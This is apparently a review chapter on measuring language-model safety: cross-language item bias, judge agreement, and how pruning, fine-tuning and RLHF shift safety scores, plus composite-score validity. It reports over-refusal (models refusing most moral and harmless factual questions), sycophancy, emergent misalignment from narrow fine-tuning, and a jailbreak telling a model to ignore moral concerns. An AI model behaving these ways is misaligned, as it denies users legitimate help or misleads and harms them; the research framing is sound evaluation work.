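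The similar check by Wang and colleagues, described earlier, doesn't test whether a factor is invariant, because their data from 18 models didn't support any factor.

The panel of 134 models from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues is the best candidate for a proper test, but even that test would be imprecise. The largest family in their study is Qwen, with 36 models. If all 36 are in the panel and are independent, the correlation of 0.89 between HarmBench and SORRY-Bench would have to drop below about 0.77 among Qwen models to differ clearly from the correlation among the other 98. The correlation of 0.52 between TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, which defines the truthfulness factor, would have to drop below about 0.18.

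### Separating the language from the prompt

Researchers compare developers by running the same prompts on different models. To compare languages, they usually run translated prompts on the same models, so the main question is whether a prompt still measures the same thing after translation.

Zhang and colleagues addressed this with the 1.9 million responses that they collected by running their models on MultiJail's prompts in ten languages. Their analysis, mentioned earlier for its finding of one main dimension across kinds of harm, extends the two-parameter model. For model $i$, prompt $j$ and language $L$, the probability of a safe response is

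$$P = \sigma\Big(a_j\big[(\theta_i + \delta_{iL}) - (b_j + \gamma_L + \tau_{jL})\big]\Big)$$

- $\theta_i$ is the model's general robustness.
- $\delta_{iL}$ is how much safer or less safe that model is in language $L$.
- $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty in English.
- $\gamma_L$ is the effect of the language on all prompts.
- $\tau_{jL}$ is the extra difficulty of this one prompt in this language, in other words its DIF.
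- $a_j$ is the prompt's discrimination.

In English, $\delta$, $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are all zero. A model with a robustness of 1 then responds safely 88% of the time to a prompt with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2. If, in Swahili, the model's own deficit is −0.3, the language effect is 0.2 and the prompt's gap is 0.5, the bracket becomes 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 and the safe rate falls to 50%. Half of the fall on the underlying scale comes from the prompt, which could not be detected by comparing safe rates alone.

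The data alone cannot separate the language effect $\gamma_L$ from the prompts' gaps $\tau_{jL}$, because adding 0.3 to $\gamma_L$ and subtracting 0.3 from every $\tau_{jL}$ leaves all the predictions unchanged. Analysts therefore need anchors, which are prompts they assume behave the same way in every language. A standard search found none that qualified in all ten languages, so Zhang and colleagues chose the 40 prompts that changed least and pulled their gaps close to zero without fixing them at zero.

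This method works less well when the gaps all run in the same direction. In simulations where half of the prompts had gaps in a realistic mix of directions, 27% of the chosen anchors were faulty. When all of those gaps made prompts harder, 60% were faulty, which is worse than choosing at random. If translation into Swahili makes most prompts harder, the method will tend to attribute the added difficulty to the language.

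The formula also assumes that a prompt's discrimination is the same in every language, since $a_j$ does not depend on $L$. This assumption is doubtful, because in a separate check even the anchors showed non-uniform DIF in an average of three of the nine other languages, compared with 5.6 for other suitable prompts.

### Where models are least safe

Earlier work had found that models are less safe in languages with little training data, but Zhang and colleagues found that 22 of their 61 configurations were least safe in English: all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of responses to English prompts were unsafe, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. The ranking of languages by safety therefore differs between developers, and a safety gap between two developers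 in English can be larger or smaller in another language.

Misunderstood prompts don't seem to explain the reversal, because only 2.2% of Grok's responses showed a lack of comprehension. The reversal also held when the reference language changed, with 19 to 22 configurations still least safe in English. But only six of the 16 base models were least safe in English, and four of those six are Grok models. The usual pattern therefore has exceptions, but this result doesn't establish how common they are.

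Prompts with better translations tended to have slightly smaller gaps, but the rank correlation was only about −0.10, so translation quality explains about 1% of the variation in the gaps. This is partly because bad translations are rare. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated only 40 of 945 translations as poor or unintelligible, including one that changed hot-wiring a car to warming it up. The average gap was 0.58 for bad translations and 0.13 for good ones.

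Even a good translation can change a prompt. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps between languages and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as an American slur with no local equivalent. The gaps for individual prompts are also less certain than the overall pattern. When the researchers changed the reference language, the lists of the 100 prompts with the largest gaps had only about 55 prompts in common on average.

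Despite these gaps, much of the structure carries over. When the researchers left out one language, they could still predict responses in that language with an AUC of 0.875. When they left out one developer, the AUC was 0.834, slightly below the 0.863 they got by looking up how other developers' models did on the same prompt in the same language. Prompts that are hard for some developers' models therefore tend to be hard for others'. Neither analysis tests whether the loadings are equal across languages or developers.

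### Difficulty carries over better than discrimination

The most direct evidence on loadings across languages comes from tests of mathematics and knowledge. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) used a set of school maths problems in 11 languages and Global MMLU, a translated knowledge test, in seven. They gave each test to just over 100 open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters and fitted item response models separately in each language, so the estimates could differ between languages.

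On the maths problems, item difficulties had an average rank correlation of 0.50 between languages in the simplest statistical model, ranging from 0.19 between French and Telugu to 0.72 between German and Russian. Discriminations were less consistent, with an average correlation of about 0.10 on both tests. They are harder to estimate, but Dhar and colleagues found strong agreement between two halves of the language models within a language, so noise probably doesn't fully explain the inconsistency.

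On average, 48% of maths items and 32% of knowledge items showed DIF in their difficulty relative to English. Science questions were more stable than questions on the humanities and social sciences. Safety prompts could well be even less stable because they depend on local laws, slang and customs, but no one has run the same analysis on them. If the discriminations of safety prompts also vary this much, a safety factor estimated in English might weight the wrong prompts in another language.

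### Prompts written for each country

Translated prompts also miss harms specific to one place. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers ten countries, each in one language. Language models drafted 450 jailbreak prompts per country, and native speakers chose the underlying requests, such as how to carry out a fraud based on South Korea's large rental deposits. A second test measures whether a model notices a cultural taboo hidden in an ordinary request.

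Attacks on ten leading models succeeded 34.5% of the time in the United States and 57.0% in the United Arab Emirates. These rates are not directly comparable, because the countries share no prompts that could serve as anchors. The models' rankings are easier to compare. Rank correlations calculated from the published attack success rates average 0.93 across all pairs of countries, and the lowest is 0.79, between the United States and the Emirates. The models' average attack success rates range from 2.8% to 98.8%, so rankings of more similar models would probably vary more between countries.

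Poor command of a language might explain why a model is less safe in it. The ten models were tested on Global MMLU in the same languages, and across the 100 combinations of model and language, accuracy correlated with attack success at −0.47. To see whether this holds within models, Choi and colleagues subtracted each model's average and each language's average. The remaining correlation was −0.03, so models were not noticeably safer in the languages they handled unusually well. The original correlation came mostly from differences between models, so it depends on which models are in the panel, as the capability correlations discussed earlier did.

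The near-zero result does not rule out an effect of language ability. Average accuracy varied only from 84.4% in Korean to 89.2% in English, and each accuracy score, based on 500 questions, has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The models may be good enough at all ten languages that the remaining differences do not matter.

Language ability matters more among 27 models built for particular countries, and it changes what the score means. Only 8.0% of attacks on the French model CroissantLLM succeeded, but 62.9% of its responses were irrelevant or incoherent and only 29.1% were proper refusals. The Indian model Sarvam-105B had a higher attack success rate, 34.7%, but it properly refused 63.7% of the prompts. A low attack success rate therefore reflects refusals in some models and irrelevant or incoherent responses in others. Adjusting the average would not fix this failure of invariance.

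### Judges in different languages

An apparent difference between languages can also come from the judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also translated their responses into five languages and had the same six judges label every version. The table shows how well the judges agreed on responses to requests about violence and crime, measured by Krippendorff's alpha:

| Language | Did the model refuse? | Is the response safe? |
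|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| French | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Arabic | 0.89 | 0.60 |
| Farsi | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Hindi | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Telugu | 0.92 | 0.42 |

The judges agreed about refusals equally well in every language, but less well about safety in Hindi and Telugu. For financial and similar advice, their agreement on safety was near zero in every language. Individual judges also changed their verdicts between translations. When they rated the safety of responses about violence, each judge's consistency across the six languages, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.37 for Command-A to 0.80 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Translation software errors could explain part of this inconsistency.

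A judge that is equally lenient towards all models in one language shifts the intercept but doesn't change their ranking. *When No Benchmark Exists* found that its more capable judges disagreed mostly in this way in Norwegian, differing more about the absolute level of safety than about which model was safer. However, its smallest judge missed 44% of the failures that the reference judge rated as serious.

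Zhang and colleagues checked their judge against two people on 30 responses per language. The average kappa was 0.96 in English, 1.00 in Arabic, Korean and Swahili, and between 0.73 and 0.74 in Bengali, Chinese and Javanese. With so few responses, one or two disagreements can account for differences of this size. If the judge did miss harmful responses more often in Bengali, Grok's advantage there would be smaller than it appears. The researchers therefore also read 300 responses from the models that did worst in English and found the labels correct. These models complied in detail in English and refused briefly in the other languages.

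## Do the dimensions move together when a model is changed?

Toxicity and privacy scores might correlate strongly across models only because developers with large safety budgets work on both problems. In that case, retraining one model solely to avoid toxic text would improve its toxicity score without changing its privacy score.

### Differences between models and changes within one

*Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) uses typing to illustrate this problem, which is well known in psychology. People make more errors when forced to type faster, yet fast typists make fewer errors than slow ones because good typists are both quick and accurate.

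Refusal can show the same reversal. A system prompt that stresses refusing makes a model refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. But if models differ mainly in how well they tell the two apart, those that refuse more harmful requests will refuse fewer harmless ones.

According to the psychologist Peter Molenaar, differences between people also describe changes within each person only when the process is ergodic. This requires that no one's data show a trend over time and that the same statistical model apply to everyone. Molenaar and Campbell write in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* that these conditions are rarely met. Language models would probably fail both, because training is meant to produce a trend and developers train their models differently.

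Data on people suggest that the difference between correlations across individuals and correlations within them matters in practice. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes an analysis of six samples in which fear and avoidance had only positive correlations across people. Within individuals, the correlations varied much more, and a few were negative.

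Researchers also dispute whether a factor can cause anything inside an individual. Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2003 that differences in a factor may cause differences in test scores between people without the factor having a causal role in any one person. Weinberger objected that if a factor is a cause at all, it must act within the person. Borsboom replied in *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), where he credited Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models.

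Researchers can test this more directly on language models than on people, because they can change one copy of a model and keep the original for comparison. If an intervention acts only through a single factor, the change in the standardised score on benchmark $j$ is

$$\Delta z_j = \lambda_j\,\Delta F + \Delta e_j$$

where $\Delta F$ is the change in the factor, $\lambda_j$ is the benchmark's loading and $\Delta e_j$ is noise. The scores need not all move in the same direction, since loadings can be negative. But the changes should keep roughly the same proportions from one intervention to the next. If fairness falls when robustness falls in one experiment, it should not rise when robustness falls in another.

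### Compressing a model

Pruning shrinks a network by setting its less important weights to zero. Lin and colleagues pruned three models in six ways each and scored them on four of TrustLLM's dimensions. One pruned version of Gemma 7B fell from 82.2 to 74.9 on ethics and from 60.1 to 52.7 on privacy, while its fairness score rose from 44.7 to 54.5. In the other five versions of Gemma, however, all four scores fell together. The average changes, calculated from the published scores, show that the pattern depends on the model:

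| Model | Ethics | Privacy | Robustness | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | −5.5 | −3.6 | −5.9 | −8.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −8.9 | −0.9 | −15.3 | +11.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.3 | −1.2 | −9.4 | +2.6 |

Robustness fell in all 18 pruned models, while fairness rose in 11 of the 12 pruned versions of Llama and Qwen. In the most extreme case, Llama's fairness score doubled from 36.0 to 72.0 as its ethics score fell from 81.3 to 59.6. A model badly damaged by pruning may stop expressing preferences between groups, which would look like fairness.

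These changes are hard to reconcile with a single factor, but the fairness scores may be unstable. Lin and colleagues also tried quantization, a milder form of compression that stores each weight less precisely. Two methods of quantizing Llama 3.2 3B raised its fairness score by 13 and 16 points, although its ethics score moved by less than two. Gemma's rise of 9.8 points is therefore smaller than the rises a milder change produced in another model. The tables give no margins of error, and all six pruned versions of a model share one baseline. If that baseline was too low, most of them would appear to improve. The drop in robustness is more convincing because it occurred every time, often by more than 10 points.

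Low-rank compression replaces each large table of weights with the product of two smaller ones. Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025), in *Decomposed Trust*, used three such methods to compress the base version of Llama 2 13B to half its size. The compressed models leaked fewer memorised email addresses from the Enron corpus but more of the personal details given in the prompt, both when asked directly and after examples of refusing. After examples of leaking, they leaked slightly less than the original. Ethics scores fell by up to 40% when the prompt had no worked examples. Fairness got worse under two methods and hardly changed under the third.

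Earlier comparisons between models did not settle whether leaking memorised data and leaking details from the prompt are separate traits. Here the two moved in opposite directions within one model, which suggests they are at least partly separate. Losing some memorised data would make the model leak less of it without making the model better at withholding details given in the prompt.

Asante and colleagues also found that robustness to altered text usually improved, whereas it always fell in the pruning study. Different scoring methods may explain much of this contradiction. Lin and colleagues averaged accuracy on robustness tasks, while Asante and colleagues measured how far accuracy drops when an attacker alters the text. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% under attack has a drop of 30 points. If compression lowers those figures to 70% and 55%, the drop shrinks to 15 points even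 though the model is less accurate on both the original and the altered text.

### Adapting a model to a profession

Fine-tuning a model for one field is a smaller intervention. Paramkusham (2026), in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, trained three small models on healthcare, legal or financial material by adding and adjusting a set of extra weights, less than half a percent of the total. Each combination had three runs that differed only in their random seed. The outcomes were accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA and the share of 200 HarmBench requests that the model did not refuse. The table gives the average changes in percentage points for two of the models:

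| Model | Field | TruthfulQA accuracy | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Healthcare | −6.9 | +10.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Legal | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Finance | −5.6 | +2.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Healthcare | −2.6 | +4.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Legal | +2.2 | +1.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Finance | +2.1 | +2.7 |

(The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests before training, so it had no refusal to lose.)

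Healthcare training made both models less truthful and less likely to refuse. Legal and financial training made Llama slightly more truthful without making it safer. Paramkusham repeated the experiment with misleading statements added to the training data. Across all 12 combinations for these two models, changes in truthfulness and in refusal correlate at 0.44. Twelve independent results could produce a correlation of up to 0.57 by chance, and these are not fully independent because they come from only two models.

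TruthfulQA accuracy had a standard deviation of at most 1.3 points between repeated runs, so Gemma's losses in healthcare and finance are clearly real. Refusal varied more, by up to 4.3 points, so the average increase of 3.3 points in unrefused requests, fewer than seven of the 200, is less certain. Results were far less stable for a method meant to preserve safety by mixing general conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness into the training data. With Gemma and the financial data, three runs of the same recipe left 2%, 15% and 69.5% of harmful requests unrefused. A study with one run could have reported any of these as the effect of the method.

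An error in the first version of the paper also made the two dimensions appear to separate. Legal training seemed to raise the share of requests that Llama did not refuse from 13% to 70% while its truthfulness improved. The keyword rule had missed refusals written with curly apostrophes. After correction, the share rose from 8.5% to 10.2%.

### Training for reasoning

Kini and colleagues compared ordinary assistants with versions that developers had trained to reason step by step. There were three training routes: fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, reinforcement learning that rewards good answers, and distillation, in which the model learns from a stronger reasoning model. These are the averages under neutral instructions:

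| Measure | Original models | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score | 17.7% | 41.9% | 31.4% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Accuracy on moral questions | 59.1% | 25.7% | 53.3% | 52.5% |
| Moral questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |

No single set of factor loadings could produce all of the changes seen after fine-tuning and distillation. Fine-tuning more than doubled toxicity but left stereotyping almost unchanged, while distillation doubled stereotyping and hardly affected toxicity. The two methods had opposite effects on privacy. When shown examples of refusing to disclose personal details, the original models leaked such details 22.4% of the time, the fine-tuned models 82.7% and the distilled models 5.1%.

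None of the training methods made every measure worse. The paper's summary chart shows reasoning models doing worse on all six dimensions, but it combines results from different methods. The safety result comes from distillation, the stereotyping result from reinforcement learning and the other four from fine-tuning.

Some of the changes within a route probably share a cause. The fine-tuned models refused most of the moral questions, which explains much of their low accuracy. They also refused 74% of the factual questions about 2023 that they were supposed to answer. But they produced more toxic text and leaked more private data, so they had not become more cautious in general.

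The size of the intervention does not explain these differences well. Kini and colleagues measured how far training had moved a model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)}\right]$$

where $P$ is the new model's probability for a response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q$ is the original's. On toxicity prompts, the divergence was 346 for a model trained by reinforcement learning and 357 for a distilled one. Average toxicity nevertheless rose by 13.7 points under reinforcement learning and by 2.6 under distillation. The divergences come from one small model per route, so the comparison is loose. The study also used models that various developers had released, which differ in training data as well as in method.

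### Training on human preferences

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) tested the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They fine-tuned four models with up to 7 billion parameters on responses that people preferred, then trained them further on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. On average, performance on the ethics test improved by 31% and toxicity barely changed, but stereotypical bias rose by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25% and privacy leakage rose by 12%.

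The opposite results for ethics and bias could both come from the model learning to say "yes" more often. In the bias test, the model sees a stereotype and gets a worse score if it agrees. In the ethics test, every action is wrong, and the model gets a better score if it agrees that the action is against human morality. A model that learned only to say "yes" more often would therefore look both more ethical and more biased. Li and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the bias result, which they attribute to sycophancy.

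Later work shows that training can also improve a dimension it was not aimed at. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), training on preferences about toxicity lowered a model's toxicity score by 0.243, while training on preferences about emotional awareness lowered it by about 0.146, or 60% as much.

Researchers can make narrower changes by steering, or adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), steering sycophantic agreement in Qwen3-30B changed that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points and the other behaviours tested by about one point. Steering is sometimes less selective. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that the side effects depended on the combination of method, model and behaviour. In Qwen2.5 7B, reducing implicit bias could make explicit bias worse.

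### When narrow training has broad effects

The strongest evidence for a shared cause is that fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned on a broad range of unrelated questions, as Betley and colleagues found in 2025. The training sets used to produce this effect usually contain harmful medical advice or code with security flaws. If dimensions such as toxicity and honesty were entirely separate inside a model, training it on bad medical advice should have made only its medical answers worse.

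In a follow-up study, *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found evidence for a partly shared cause. They measured how fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activity, and the shifts on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with those on unrelated evaluation prompts. They also varied the learning schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. This suggests that the broad change is hard to avoid once the model learns the narrow task.

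The misalignment was also reported to be uneven across questions. The models' internal activity on the evaluation prompts before fine-tuning could predict their alignment scores afterwards, so the effect depends on the original model as well as the new data. Either a single factor with different loadings or several overlapping causes could produce this unevenness.

Fine-tuning can do damage even when the data are harmless. Asante and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on mathematics. Under a jailbreak that told the model to ignore moral concerns, the share of immoral actions it called "not wrong" rose from 10.2% before training to 91.8% after. All of the actions counted were immoral, so a model that had started answering "not wrong" to everything would produce the same jump. Leakage of memorised emails showed no consistent change. To separate the effect of harmful content from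 that of fine-tuning, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) pairs insecure code with secure code, and bad medical advice with good.

Broad misalignment is consistent with the compression and reasoning results. Harmful training examples all push a model towards the same kind of conduct, so learning a general disposition to behave badly may be an easy way to fit them. Pruning damages whatever depends on the removed weights, without pushing the model towards any particular conduct, so it can worsen one model's ethics and make another's answers appear fairer.

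The two sets of studies also use the word "broad" differently. Misalignment experiments typically use one language model to judge the answers to varied questions for general misalignment. They show that bad conduct spreads from topic to topic, but they do not measure privacy leakage or robustness to altered text. Those scores depend partly on memory and skill, so they could move independently even if a tendency towards bad conduct spread across topics.

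The evidence that dimensions can move separately covers more kinds of intervention than the evidence that they move together, but much of it comes from small or old models, and some of the apparent separations come from scoring. The differences between reasoning routes are larger than the few points of noise seen in ordinary fine-tuning, though a recipe as unstable as the one that mixed in safety conversations could produce gaps of that size. Some dimensions therefore probably share causes within a model and others do not, but a developer cannot tell which ones do from a factor found by comparing models.

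## What can a single composite safety score mean?

HELM Safety averages five benchmark scores into one number per model, which readers can interpret in two ways. In a reflective reading, the five scores are all effects of one trait, much as the height of the liquid in a thermometer is an effect of temperature, and averaging them reduces measurement error. In a formative reading, the designers combine the scores because each one matters, and no single trait underlies them. The standard example is socioeconomic status, which researchers often compute from income, education and occupational prestige. A pay rise increases a person's status without increasing their education.

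### A trait or a total

Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, call a total of this kind a composite. Leaving out a constant, they write it as

$$C_i = w_1x_{i1} + w_2x_{i2} + \dots + w_Qx_{iQ}$$

where $x_{iq}$ is here model $i$'s score on benchmark $q$ and $w_q$ is that benchmark's weight. Unlike the factor model, this formula has no error term, and the weights do not estimate the effect of any cause. The parts need not even belong to one concept. (Some writers also use "formative" for the causes of a trait, as when job loss causes stress. Bollen and Bauldry keep these separate from composites.)

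If one trait causes all the scores, as the reflective reading assumes, they should generally correlate, so a missing general factor undermines that reading. It does not affect the formative reading, which treats the composite as a total whose parts can correlate in any way or not at all. Leaking medical records and helping to build a weapon, for example, are both harmful whether or not the same models do both. Finding a strong general factor would not settle how much each harm should count.

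The choice of reading also affects what counts as error. Disagreement between benchmarks counts as noise in Gringras's reliability coefficient of 0.251, which makes sense if each benchmark is a sample from a larger pool of safety tests. If the designers instead chose each benchmark for the specific property it tests, the disagreement is part of what they wanted to measure.

### Two views of validity

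Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The concept of validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A formative index can be a useful summary, but by this standard it does not measure an attribute called safety. Stewart and colleagues applied the standard to HarmBench. They found more than one dimension in the responses, so they saw no need to test the causal condition.

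The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats validity as a property of how scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. In his approach, anyone who wants to use a score sets out the steps that lead from the responses to the decision and checks whether each one is plausible. More ambitious claims need more evidence. A company that uses the HELM Safety average to drop the few lowest-scoring models before a closer review is making a modest claim. If it uses the same average to pick a model for a crisis helpline, it needs evidence about how the models respond to people in distress.

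Stewart and colleagues make a similar distinction. They accept that a composite score can rank models by overall safety, which is enough for some purposes, but it cannot show that one model is safer than another on any particular attribute.

Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that "validity" has covered two incompatible concerns: what a score means and whether a given use of it is justified. The distinction is helpful here because a safety composite can have a clear meaning and still be a bad basis for choosing a model.

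### What averaging does to opposed benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues examined seven composites built from their eight benchmarks. For each one, they calculated the average correlation between its parts. They then estimated the composite from 25 adaptively chosen items and correlated the resulting ranking of held-out models with the ranking from the full composite. The table lists this second correlation as "recovery".

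| Composite | Average correlation between parts | Recovery from 25 items |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, with OR-Bench-Hard reversed | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| AdvBench and Health-ORSC | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Five harm benchmarks | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| All eight, as scored | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Health-ORSC, OR-Bench-Hard and TruthfulQA | −0.16 | 0.69 |
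| HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, as scored | −0.18 | 0.79 |

The first and last rows contain the same three benchmarks. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing earns the points, makes all three rise together.

The variance of an average shows why this helps. For $k$ standardised scores with an average correlation of $\bar r$, it is

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1+(k-1)\bar r}{k}$$

With three benchmarks, reversing OR-Bench-Hard raises the variance from 0.21 to 0.85, so the typical difference between models doubles. The noise in a 25-item estimate probably changes much less, which makes the models easier to rank.

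With all eight benchmarks and 25 randomly chosen items, reversing OR-Bench-Hard also raised recovery from 0.65 to 0.82. Choosing the items adaptively without reversing anything gave only 0.79. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that evaluators should check whether the parts of a composite point in the same direction before looking for efficient ways to estimate it.

The reversed composite measures strictness coherently, but it doesn't measure safety. A model that refuses every request gets 100%. A model that refuses every harmful request and answers every harmless one gets 67%, because it scores zero on the reversed OR-Bench-Hard. The original scoring swaps these results, so the better model scores higher.

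Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call a composite with opposed parts incoherent, which is a fair criticism if someone presents the composite as a measure of one trait. For a formative index, low recovery mainly means that it needs more items.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose a suite has one test of harmful requests and one of harmless requests, and gives them equal weight:

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Average | Average with the second test reversed |
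|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 55% | 75% | 70% |
| Model B | 60% | 90% | 75% | 35% |

The ordinary average ranks models in the same order as Youden's J, so by either measure these two models are equally good at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Which one is better to deploy depends on who will use it and for what.

Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and the test results hold in real use. Per 1,000 requests, model A gives 0.05 harmful answers and refuses about 450 people needlessly. Model B gives 0.4 harmful answers and refuses about 100 people needlessly. Model A is the better choice only if one harmful answer is at least 1,000 times as bad as one needless refusal. If one request in ten is harmful, the figure drops to nine. (Tests of over-refusal use unusually tricky prompts, so needless refusals would be much rarer in practice.)

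### Where the weights come from

An equal-weight average of benchmarks gives more weight to behaviors that more of the benchmarks test, which nobody may have intended. Five of the eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used test refusal of harmful requests, and only OR-Bench-Hard is a dedicated test of over-refusal. If a model's refusal rate rises by 10 percentage points on all six, it gains 10 points on each of the five and loses 10 on OR-Bench-Hard. If its scores on the other two benchmarks stay the same, its average rises by 5 points.

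The same thing happens within a benchmark, where item counts set weights that few people would choose on purpose. In the HELM version of HarmBench, 100 of the 398 items ask for copyrighted text and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. Failing every copyright item therefore lowers a model's score by 25 points, compared with 14 for failing every chemical and biological item.

A benchmark's effective weight also depends on how much its scores vary across models. If scores on one benchmark have a standard deviation of 20 points and scores on an unrelated one have a standard deviation of 2, the first accounts for 99% of the variance in their average. Scores on three of HELM Safety's benchmarks are close to the maximum, so those benchmarks affect the ranking much less than their equal weights suggest.

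Standardising the scores removes differences in spread, but equal weights are still arbitrary. *Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* discusses this problem in social science. Population change is easy to compute because births, deaths and migration are all measured in people, but income and education have no common unit. Neither do leaked email addresses and stereotyped answers.

The paper describes an objection from the methodologist Jeffrey Edwards, who compares such totals to a survey question that asks about several things at once. Total cholesterol, for example, combines two types that affect heart disease differently, so the effect of a change in the total depends on which type changed. A five-point rise in a safety average is similarly ambiguous because it could come from fewer harmful answers or fewer needless refusals.

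Edwards would abandon formative measurement. The paper's own proposal is to tailor the weights to a stated outcome. Researchers who want to predict life expectancy from socioeconomic status may need different weights from those who want to predict happiness, and they should present the results as different indices. For a safety suite, the outcome could be expected harm in a particular service:

$$R_i = \sum_k p_k\, f_{ik}\, s_k$$

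Here $p_k$ is the share of requests that carry risk $k$, $f_{ik}$ is how often model $i$ fails on those requests, and $s_k$ is how bad a failure is. Benchmarks estimate only $f_{ik}$.

In *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) recommend that AI adopt the definition of risk used in safety engineering, likelihood times severity. They reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of responses that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. In one of their illustrations, systems with similar benchmark scores differ tenfold in implied risk once the calculation includes how common the risky requests are. They also point out that halving a toxicity score may not halve the harm to users, because few benchmarks have scales tied to real-world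 outcomes.

The designers of an index should therefore state its purpose, justify its weights and say what it leaves out. Only 34% of the benchmarks in the review say what they leave out. Bean and colleagues found similar gaps in their broader review of 445 language-model benchmarks. About 61% define what they measure as a combination of several things, but only 53% present evidence of validity and 16% use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The reviewers advise measuring each component separately, though they accept that combining measures can help when no single one is adequate.

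### Profiles, thresholds and factor scores

The simplest alternative to a composite is a profile, with a separate score for each behaviour. It would show that models A and B are different. A profile can also require few test items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three 25-item tests, one for each of their factors, and the resulting rankings of held-out models correlated with the full rankings at 0.83 to 0.94. Choosing which behaviours to score is difficult, because a profile with a separate score for every named dimension could count one behaviour several times and combine others in a single score.

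Minimum thresholds prevent a strength in one area from making up for a weakness in another. If a buyer requires at least 70% on both tests, models A and B fail and a model with 75% on each passes, even though all three have the same average. Safety engineers do something similar when they set a maximum probability of dangerous failure.

Thresholds are sensitive to noise, though. On a test with 200 independent items, a model with a true pass rate of 72% falls below a 70% threshold about a quarter of the time. If the model has to pass eight such tests, it will fail at least one about nine times in ten. Buyers therefore need long tests or some allowance for error.

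Factor scores take their weights from the correlations between benchmarks, so they suit the reflective reading. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), Federiakin ranked models by a factor score and found advantages over raw benchmark scores. But a factor score depends on a sound factor model. In *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025), a one-factor model of an older capability leaderboard fitted poorly at first. The analysis then allowed pairs of benchmarks to correlate for reasons outside the factor, but adding the third of these correlations gave one benchmark a negative variance, which is impossible.

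A more basic problem for safety suites is that factor scores are based on how behaviours correlate, not on whether they are desirable. A one-factor score for the eight safety benchmarks, for example, would generally penalise models for answering harmless requests, because OR-Bench-Hard loads negatively.

A profile with a few thresholds for the most serious harms seems the best default for a public leaderboard, because its users have different needs. A weighted index makes more sense for a single service whose operator can estimate how common and how serious each risk is.

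### When more is not better

All of these options assume that a higher score on each part is better. That is reasonable for a failure rate turned upside down, but not for a tendency such as caution, where both too little and too much cause problems. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities and give each item an ideal band. Before an adjustment that brings the peak up to 1, the probability of success is

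$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's propensity, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits of the band and $a$ sets how sharply success falls off outside it. If the upper limit is infinite, the second term becomes 1 and the formula turns into the ordinary two-parameter model, in which more is always better.

One of their examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model takes the 1% chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, so both choose incorrectly.

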